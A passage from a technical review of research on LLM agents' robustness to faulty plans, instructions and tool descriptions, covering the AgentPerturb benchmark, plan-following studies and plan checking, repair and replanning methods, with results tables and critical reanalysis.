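AgentPerturb, the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, covers much newer models and a wider range of faults. It uses 25 tasks from each of two existing benchmarks. APEX-Agents has professional tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, with partial credit for partly correct answers. Toolathlon has long tasks in realistic software applications, graded pass or fail.

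The researchers damaged one of four inputs at a time: the user's request, the task procedures, the context from earlier in the conversation, or the tool descriptions. They made each input incomplete, redundant or incorrect, producing 12 damaged versions of every task. One language model made the edits, and another checked that each edit left the goal unchanged and the task solvable. If the missing information was necessary, the agent could ask a simulated user for it.

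The procedures include plans, policies and notes on using tools. An incomplete plan might lack an essential step or the name of a tool that a step needs. A redundant plan might contain at least 300 words of unrelated tutorials. The incorrect plans contain fairly mild mistakes, such as a misspelled tool name or a swapped argument name, because the editing model was told not to change numbers, dates or people's identities. These mistakes are less severe than the replaced item names that ruined SCOPE's performance.

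The paper also has no condition that reorders a plan's steps. One illustration shows a procedure that has the agent merge code before testing it, but the paper's list of plan edits doesn't include swapping steps, and the results don't isolate the effect of order.

The table gives each model's score on the original tasks, its average score on the damaged versions, and the share of the original score it lost.

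| Model | APEX-Agents: original | Damaged | Loss | Toolathlon: original | Damaged | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1% |
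| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 18.7 | 22.1% |
| **Average** | **70.3** | **55.0** | **21.8%** | **25.0** | **18.4** | **26.4%** |

Every model's score fell on both benchmarks, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest original score on APEX-Agents and the largest loss. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both originally scored 64.0, but Qwen3.8-Max lost nearly three times as much.

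The Toolathlon percentages are imprecise because the agents completed so few of the original tasks. GLM-5.2 completed 4 of 25, with one attempt at each. Its 56% loss would have been 41% if it had completed one fewer and 65% if it had completed one more, assuming the same results on the damaged versions.

On APEX-Agents, damaging the procedures did the most harm, and incorrect procedures hurt slightly more than any other combination of input and damage. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request was by far the most harmful change. This ranking comes from only five of the ten models, the ones with detailed results on both benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Max account for 83% of the points those five lost on APEX-Agents, so the finding about procedures may largely describe two fragile models. The benchmark also has no condition that removes the procedures, so it can't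 show whether a faulty procedure is worse than none.

More capable models tended to lose less of their score, but the link is weak and not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on a general capability index, but on APEX-Agents one lost 4.4% of its score and the other lost 46.6%. A model's robustness on one benchmark also did not predict its robustness on the other.

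Xu and colleagues also found that Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average when an input was damaged. The typical successful run used about as many tokens as with undamaged input, but a few very long runs raised the average, including some in which the agent kept guessing how to call a tool.

### Agents rarely question what they read

To see why agents fail, Xu and colleagues read all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed the original task but failed a damaged version. In 27, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and in two it expressed a passing doubt. In the last, it clearly identified a problem, concluded that it couldn't do the task and stopped without asking the user or rechecking the source. The agent never suspected in any of the 30 cases that someone had altered an instruction, the context or a tool.

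The most common first mistake, in 13 of the cases, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it through to the answer. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often the agent noticed a fault and recovered. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the most fragile model on APEX-Agents, so other models may notice more faults.

One case shows how a small omission in a plan can derail an agent that has everything it needs. The task was to calculate how much value a company would gain by buying another. The correct method is to subtract the multiple that the buyer pays from the multiple at which the buyer's own shares trade, then multiply by the target's earnings:

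(17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars

The researchers deleted the figure 17.1 from a sketch of the plan in the earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could read. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings mentioned in its procedure. It then multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported 2,097.0, which is the purchase price. The request told the agent to hold the buyer's multiples constant, which was a clue, but the agent dismissed this instruction as irrelevant.

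In another case, the researchers changed a plan sketch to direct the agent to an internal policy note instead of earlier legal filings. The agent never opened the filing that would have settled the question. It worked out the relevant rule correctly but then deferred to a draft memo that contradicted it. The same model answered correctly in the undamaged versions of both tasks, so it was capable of the reasoning, but the faulty plan narrowed what it looked for.

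Errors that look plausible may be more dangerous than obvious ones. When Xu and colleagues rewrote the description of a tool, Hunyuan-3-High's success fell by 21.1 points. It fell by only 5.3 points when they removed a tool and 4.3 when they added a fake one. A tool with a false description still runs and produces no error message, whereas a call to a missing tool fails at once. Each figure comes from about 20 damaged tasks, and the tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. A plan to "dig sand" could mislead an agent in a similar way, because the agent would collect sand and see no problem until it tried to make bricks.

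Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Blind Following*, also report critical failures among web agents that received noisy or underspecified instructions.

### Correcting a plan or ignoring it

A language-model agent that succeeds despite a faulty plan may have corrected the fault, or it may have largely ignored the plan, as the robots did with their commands.

Oota and colleagues tested how closely agents follow plans. They had three language models write plans for tasks from four benchmarks, then gave each plan back as text to the model that wrote it. A program checked whether the agent carried out every step in the planned order, allowing any number of other actions in between. Agents did so in fewer than half of runs on three of the benchmarks. The lowest figure was 12%, for Gemma-4-26B on software bugs.

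Agents followed longer plans less often. In the household game ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B followed 50% of plans with four or five steps and 5% of those with six or seven. Some decline is inevitable, because skipping a single step counts as not following the plan. An agent with a constant 80% chance of following each step would follow about 37% of the shorter plans and 23% of the longer ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came close to this, at 37% and 21%. Gemma-4-26B's rate fell much further than a constant chance per step would predict, so it seems to have abandoned long plans more readily.

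These percentages are rough. Two people who judged 100 of the runs agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and the program agreed with each of them about as often.

The next table compares agents that have no plan, agents that receive a plan as text, and agents that run inside software that takes them through a fixed plan step by step.

| Benchmark | Model | Text plans followed in order | Success: no plan | Plan as text | Enforced fixed plan |
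| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27.4% | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6-35B | 23.7% | 53.5% | 54.0% | 55.0% |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4-26B | 21.5% | 11.2% | 15.3% | 51.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25.4% | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6-35B | 23.5% | 17.9% | 22.3% | 30.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemma-4-26B | 12.1% | 12.7% | 12.6% | 24.7% |
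| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.9% | 45.5% | 47.2% | 37.2% |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6-35B | 42.2% | 33.2% | 33.8% | 36.4% |
| WebArena | Gemma-4-26B | 61.4% | 31.8% | 30.4% | 29.0% |

Giving the agent its plan as text raised or lowered success by at most 4.4 points. On Mind2Web, a test of website use in which these agents completed at most 6% of tasks, the plan made all three models slightly worse. Because the agent gains so little from its own plan, removing a step would not hurt it much, but a misleading plan still could.

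Enforcing the plan raised Gemma-4-26B's success rate on ALFWorld from 15.3% to 51.5%. The plans were evidently useful, but the agent had been failing to carry them out. On WebArena, however, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did ten points worse with an enforced plan than with a text plan. Being free to depart from the plan may have helped there, since websites often respond in ways that a planner can't foresee. Oota and colleagues obtained much larger gains with other kinds of enforced planning, up to 91.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on ALFWorld, but that method tries several plans and keeps the best result, so the gain doesn't come only from making the agent follow its plan.

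Oota and colleagues also asked a language model to rate the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, without seeing what happened next. The ratings had almost no connection with success. This is more likely because nearly all the plans got high ratings (the averages for text plans were about 2.8), leaving little variation to explain, than because the agents ignored their plans. The connection was just as weak when software enforced a fixed plan. The study didn't include deliberately damaged plans, which would have given a wider range of quality.

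Comparing an agent's success with no plan, a good plan and a damaged plan can help show whether it ignores plans or corrects them. An agent that ignores plans should do about equally well in all three cases. An agent that corrects them should do better with a good plan than with none, and almost as well with a damaged plan as with a good one.

By this standard, none of the three studies shows much sign of correction. The general-purpose agents in Oota and colleagues seem to mostly ignore their plans. In the failed runs that Xu and colleagues audited, the agent instead relied too much on a damaged input. In the coding study, plans with missing phases hurt performance, so the models were clearly using their plans to some extent.

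Devstral-small seems to have followed the plan's content but not its order. When the plan asked for a closing summary, the model evidently wrote one, because its compliance score barely changed and skipping the summary would have lowered it. When the plan asked it to run the existing tests first, it ran them only after navigating. When the plan put the patch before reproduction, it kept the order it had already learned. This would help explain why leaving out reproduction hurt Devstral-small notably, while moving it hurt only moderately.

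## Can checking or replanning make up for a faulty plan?

Checking and replanning can fix many faulty plans, but their success depends heavily on the information the checker has. A program with a complete description of what every action requires can turn almost any plan into a working one. A language model that only reads the plan can remove some repeated or misplaced steps, but it rarely finds missing ones. Replanning during execution helps if the mistake becomes apparent while the agent can still undo it.

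### Checking a plan before the robot moves

VerifyLLM, the checker that Grigorev and colleagues published in July 2025, edits a finished plan in four stages:

1. A language model translates the task description into linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what has to happen and when.
2. The model reads each step of the plan, along with the steps around it and the conditions in the formula.
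3. It keeps the step, deletes it, moves it or inserts a missing prerequisite.
4. The system goes through the plan again until nothing changes.

In the tea example, VerifyLLM adds a tea bag before the hot water and deletes the second "pour tea".

The researchers compared VerifyLLM with three simpler prompts on household plans from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The table gives the average number of errors per plan, relative to a reference plan.

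| Check | Model doing the checking | Missing steps | Extra steps | Order errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 10.28 | 9.14 | 16.48 |
| Neighboring pairs of steps | Llama 3.2 1B | 10.38 | 11.40 | 19.04 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Llama 3.2 1B | 10.38 | 9.35 | 16.80 |
| Reasoning with nearby steps in view | Llama 3.2 1B | 10.38 | 13.47 | 22.84 |
| VerifyLLM | Llama 3.2 1B | 11.18 | 9.13 | 15.12 |
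| VerifyLLM | Claude | 10.17 | 8.32 | 9.47 |

All three simpler prompts made the plans slightly worse, and one raised order errors from 16.48 to 22.84. VerifyLLM did much better with Claude, but the simpler prompts were not tested with Claude. With Llama as the checker, VerifyLLM reduced order errors only to 15.12 and increased missing steps, probably because it deleted some steps that the tasks needed. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the stronger model.

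The logic contributes little. Without the translation stage, VerifyLLM on Claude left 9.80 order errors instead of 9.47. The paper's sample formula for making tea suggests a reason:

F(heat water) ∧ F(add tea) ∧ F(serve)

Here F means "eventually" and ∧ means "and". The formula requires all three events but doesn't specify their order, so a plan that serves the tea before heating the water satisfies it.

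Even the drop to 9.47 may have little to do with better ordering. The order count can't exceed the number of steps in a plan, so the original plans averaged at least 16 steps. They contained about nine different actions that weren't in the reference and probably few that were, so many of their steps were repeats. Deleting repeats shortens a plan and lowers its order count, even if the remaining steps are in no better order. Grigorev and colleagues didn't run the plans, so the counts can't show whether more of them worked.

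### Why a missing step is harder to find

Missing steps fell only slightly, from 10.38 with the simpler prompts to 10.17 with VerifyLLM on Claude. If the oven plan lists "fire bricks" before "dig clay", a checker can compare the two steps to check their order. If "dig clay" is absent, detecting the omission requires information about what bricks are made from and whether the agent already has clay. VerifyLLM is given the task and the plan but not the agent's inventory.

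Adding a missing step is also more open-ended than moving a misplaced one. A misplaced step in a five-step plan can move to only four other positions, while a new step could be any action. An inserted step improves the score only if it matches an action in the reference, so "collect clay" gets no credit if the reference has "dig clay". VerifyLLM may therefore have added a few more useful steps than were counted.

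Checking a plan is much easier with a formal list of preconditions, because a missing step then leaves a later step with an unmet precondition. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), GPT-5 translated plans into a formal model, which a program then checked. On a simplified set of PlanBench problems, this method reached an F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, of 96.3%. VerifyLLM's best F1 score on household plans was 65%. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, but PlanBench does specify every action's preconditions.

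A checker can also screen subgoals before a reinforcement learner pursues them. *LLMV-AgE* (Chi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft with 22 tasks (*Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). It checks whether a subgoal makes sense and whether the environment allows it, then revises invalid plans. In the oven example, the first check might reject "dig sand" as a step toward bricks, and the second might reject "dig clay" where there is no clay.

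Chi and colleagues report that the checks significantly improved exploration and made the learned policy more robust.

### Giving the plan to a classical planner

Given a formal description of the task, a classical planner can repair a plan as well as check it. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a planner that starts from a candidate plan and fixes flaws until none remain. For comparison, they also started LPG from an empty plan and from a random plan of the same length as GPT-4's.

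| Task | Search steps from an empty plan | From a random plan | From GPT-4's plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stacking blocks | 15.8 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Delivering packages | 77.5 | 144.4 | 51.3 |
| Stacking blocks, with misleading names | 15.8 | 20.5 | 16.1 |

Every repaired plan was valid. Starting from GPT-4's plans saved LPG some work on the first two tasks but not on the third, where the names gave no useful clues. It also led to longer solutions, averaging 10.8 steps for block stacking, compared with 8.5 when LPG started from an empty plan.

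The savings on faulty plans may be smaller than the table suggests, because about a third of GPT-4's block-stacking plans were already correct. If the average includes those plans and they needed no search, LPG took an average of about 14 search steps to repair each faulty plan, close to the 15.8 it needed when it started without a plan.

Valmeekam and colleagues also had GPT-4 repair failed plans. A program called VAL identified the errors in a plan, and GPT-4 wrote a new one, for up to 15 rounds. Of 50 failed plans for each task, GPT-4 eventually fixed 82% for block stacking and 70% for package delivery, but only 10% for block stacking with misleading names. When people did the planning, the 48 who saw GPT-4's suggestions did no better at block stacking than the 49 who didn't, and three accepted a wrong suggestion.

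More recent work gives less reason to start from a language model's plan. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, kept the opening part of each plan that made progress along a reference solution and had a classical planner complete the rest. In their 2026 tests, which included frontier models and small open ones, the planner could complete every plan, but about 60% of the plans had no opening worth keeping, so the planner had to produce the whole solution itself. This test is stricter than LPG's because it discards any good steps that come after the plan leaves the reference path.

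Armony and colleagues also tried simple edits, such as rotating the order of the steps or swapping object names. On tasks with two-step solutions, these edits raised the success rate by 27.6% for models from 2025 but by only 11.1% for newer ones. A small edit therefore seems less likely to fix a faulty plan from a newer model.

The results also show that a checker has to test whether a plan reaches the goal, as well as whether any step is blocked. On a set of satellite tasks, 97% of GPT 6 Sol's plans ran to the end, but only 39% reached the goal.

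The larger limitation is that a classical planner needs the preconditions and effects of every action. Given these for the oven task, the planner could produce the whole plan without a language model.

### Correcting the planner instead of the plan

Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, use a checker only while preparing the planner. The language model solves practice problems in small, labeled operations, such as listing the moves available from a square. A program finds the first illegal move in each attempt, works out what the operation should have produced, and adds that answer to the prompt as an example. One such example might show that the agent can move only north or south from square (3, 4). After practice, the prompt stays fixed and the planner works without a checker.

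The test used DeepSeek V3 on an 8×8 grid where the agent has to get from one room to another. A plan is valid if it never leaves the grid or crosses a wall.

| Method | Valid plans | Plans that reach the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrections from 60 practice problems | 89% | 89% |
| Same prompt format, no corrections | 40% | 33% |
| Most common of five plans | 59% | 45% |
| Checker's feedback during planning | 55% | 45% |
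| Complete solutions to similar problems | 21% | 9% |

The corrections took up about 2,000 characters of the prompt, compared with about 20,000 for the complete solutions. A complete solution mostly shows steps the model can already do, while every correction addresses a mistake it made.

Kumar and Cohen tested the effect of faulty corrections by adding, removing or replacing a move in a random share of them. This test used a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a harder 10×10 maze.

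| Source of the corrections | Valid plans | Plans that reach the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program, undamaged | 57% | 55% |
| Program, 10% damaged | 51% | 48% |
| Program, 20% damaged | 47% | 46% |
| Program, 50% damaged | 36% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 35% |

With half the corrections damaged, the planner scored 37% lower for valid plans than it did with undamaged corrections. It still solved 35% of the mazes, compared with 19% for the same model with an ordinary step-by-step prompt and no corrections. That baseline is only approximate because the prompts differ in format, but bad corrections don't seem to have been worse than none.

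This decline is much gentler than SCOPE's decline with wrong item names, since a faulty correction may still list some of the right moves, and the model has a map of the maze to compare it with.

Corrections from Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about as useful as half-damaged ones from the program, even though Sonnet also had the map. A program still located each mistake in this test, so a language model that also had to find them might do worse.

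Legal moves don't guarantee a solution. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, the corrected planner wrote valid plans 46% of the time but solved only 20% of the puzzles.

### Replanning during execution

Another approach is to plan less in advance. ADaPT, which Prasad and colleagues published in 2024, has the executor try a task first and splits it into smaller tasks only if the executor fails. It can split those again if the executor fails at them too. An agent building an oven might make the planks without help and need a breakdown only for the bricks. Writing fewer subgoals leaves fewer chances to write a wrong one, but the agent has to recognize its failures, and every failed attempt takes time and perhaps uses up materials. SCOPE's manager instead adapts by choosing each new subgoal based on the agent's current inventory.

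*Plan-and-Patch* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewrites only the faulty part of a plan. After a failed run, a language model reads the record of actions and results and picks the steps to change. The planner rewrites those steps, and the agent restarts the task. The researchers compared a diffusion planner, which can fill a gap using the text on both sides, with a conventional planner of the same size, which writes from left to right.

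Much of the difficulty in repairing a plan was finding the fault. On 175 failed plans from ALFWorld and TextCraft, repairs by either planner worked about 30% of the time when a judge with a reference plan chose which steps to repair. When the steps were chosen using only the record of the run, repairs worked 17% of the time for the diffusion model and 21% for the conventional one.

The overall gains that Kumar and colleagues report are probably too high for real use. They give the diffusion model's success rate in ALFWorld as 44.0% before repair and 59.9% after, and attribute the increase to repairs based on the record alone. But the second figure matches the 28.4% repair rate for runs where the judge had a reference plan:

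44.0% + (56.0% × 0.284) = 59.9%

At the 14.3% rate for repairs based on the record, success would rise only to about 52%.

*From Failures to Supervision* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a planner to recover from unexpected events. In its system, DynamicEnvPlan, the planner picks one action at a time in a simulated household. During both training and testing, a second component disrupts the household, usually twice per episode, for example by closing a cabinet the agent needs, switching off an appliance or making an action fail.

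A third component has access to the simulator's true state during training only. When the planner proposes an unsafe or useless action, this component replaces it with a better one. A small model, Qwen3-VL 4B, learns from the corrected runs. The table shows results on 21 test tasks with disturbances.

| Planner | Tasks completed | Recovery from invalid actions | Invalid actions repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
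| Qwen3-VL 4B, no extra training | 33% | 17% | 29% |
| After basic task training | 48% | 47% | 28% |
| After recovery training as well | 76% | 69% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 36% | 25% |

The small model completed as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, but there were only 21 tasks, so one task changes the completion rate by almost five percentage points. The small model also recovered from its own mistakes more often than either larger model.

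The corrections seem to have mattered more than the disturbances. After the model's basic training, Yuan and colleagues gave it the same amount of further training in one of three ways. It completed 33% of the tasks after training on more ordinary runs, 43% after disturbed runs without corrections, and 76% after disturbed runs with corrections. The planner also needed memory, and completed no test tasks without a record of its last five steps.

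The trained planner recovered from 26 of 35 disturbances, and in 24 of those it was making progress again at its next decision. Most disturbances therefore had a quick remedy, such as reopening a door. The system disturbs the world rather than a written plan, and it allows only disturbances that the agent can recover from. This is good evidence that a planner can learn to cope with a changed situation, but it doesn't show that the planner would notice a missing or misordered step in a written plan.

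### What the remedies cost

VerifyLLM makes at least one separate request to the language model for every step of a plan on each pass. GPT-4 needed between three and four rounds of feedback on average for the block and package plans it managed to fix. In Plan-and-Patch, a repair took 8 to 14 seconds on average, compared with 14 to 40 seconds for a new plan, but the agent then had to run the whole task again.

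Kumar and Cohen's corrections and DynamicEnvPlan shift most of the work to the preparation stage. The corrections need a program that encodes the rules. DynamicEnvPlan's two rounds of training took only 21 minutes in total, but collecting the data required a detailed simulator and GPT-5.4. Periodic plan reminders, which helped coding agents, take little work by comparison, but they repeat any errors in the plan.

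A checker can also damage plans that would have worked. Suppose that a share *p* of plans work, and that the checker fixes a share *r* of the faulty ones and breaks a share *b* of the working ones. The share that works after the check is

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

and the check helps only if

*b* < *r*(1 − *p*) / *p*

If only 20% of plans work before checking, a checker that fixes 20% of the faulty ones improves the overall success rate as long as it breaks fewer than 80% of the working ones. If 75% work before checking, the same checker must break fewer than about 7%. In the tool-use test by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o was close to the lower starting rate and GPT-5 to the higher one, so a checker that improved GPT-4o's plans could easily make GPT-5's worse.

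### Faults that remain out of reach

Replanning can't undo an irreversible step, such as burning planks that the agent can't replace. Checking the step first could prevent this, but the checker would have to know that there are no more logs. Plan-and-Patch avoids the problem by returning to the start, which is easy in a game but often impossible elsewhere.

Localized corrections have trouble with irreversible steps because they show whether a move is legal, not whether it leads to a dead end. In Sokoban, pushing a box into a corner is legal but can make the puzzle unsolvable. Kumar and Cohen report that the share of valid plans that entered such a trap fell from 50% to 10% after 210 practice problems. However, they say their version had no boxes to push, so it's unclear what counted as a trap.

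If an agent replans only after an error, latent failures such as cutting salad on a board used for raw chicken never trigger a repair. Other failures don't come from the plan. If a robot picks up its usual object whatever the command, correcting the command won't change what it picks up.
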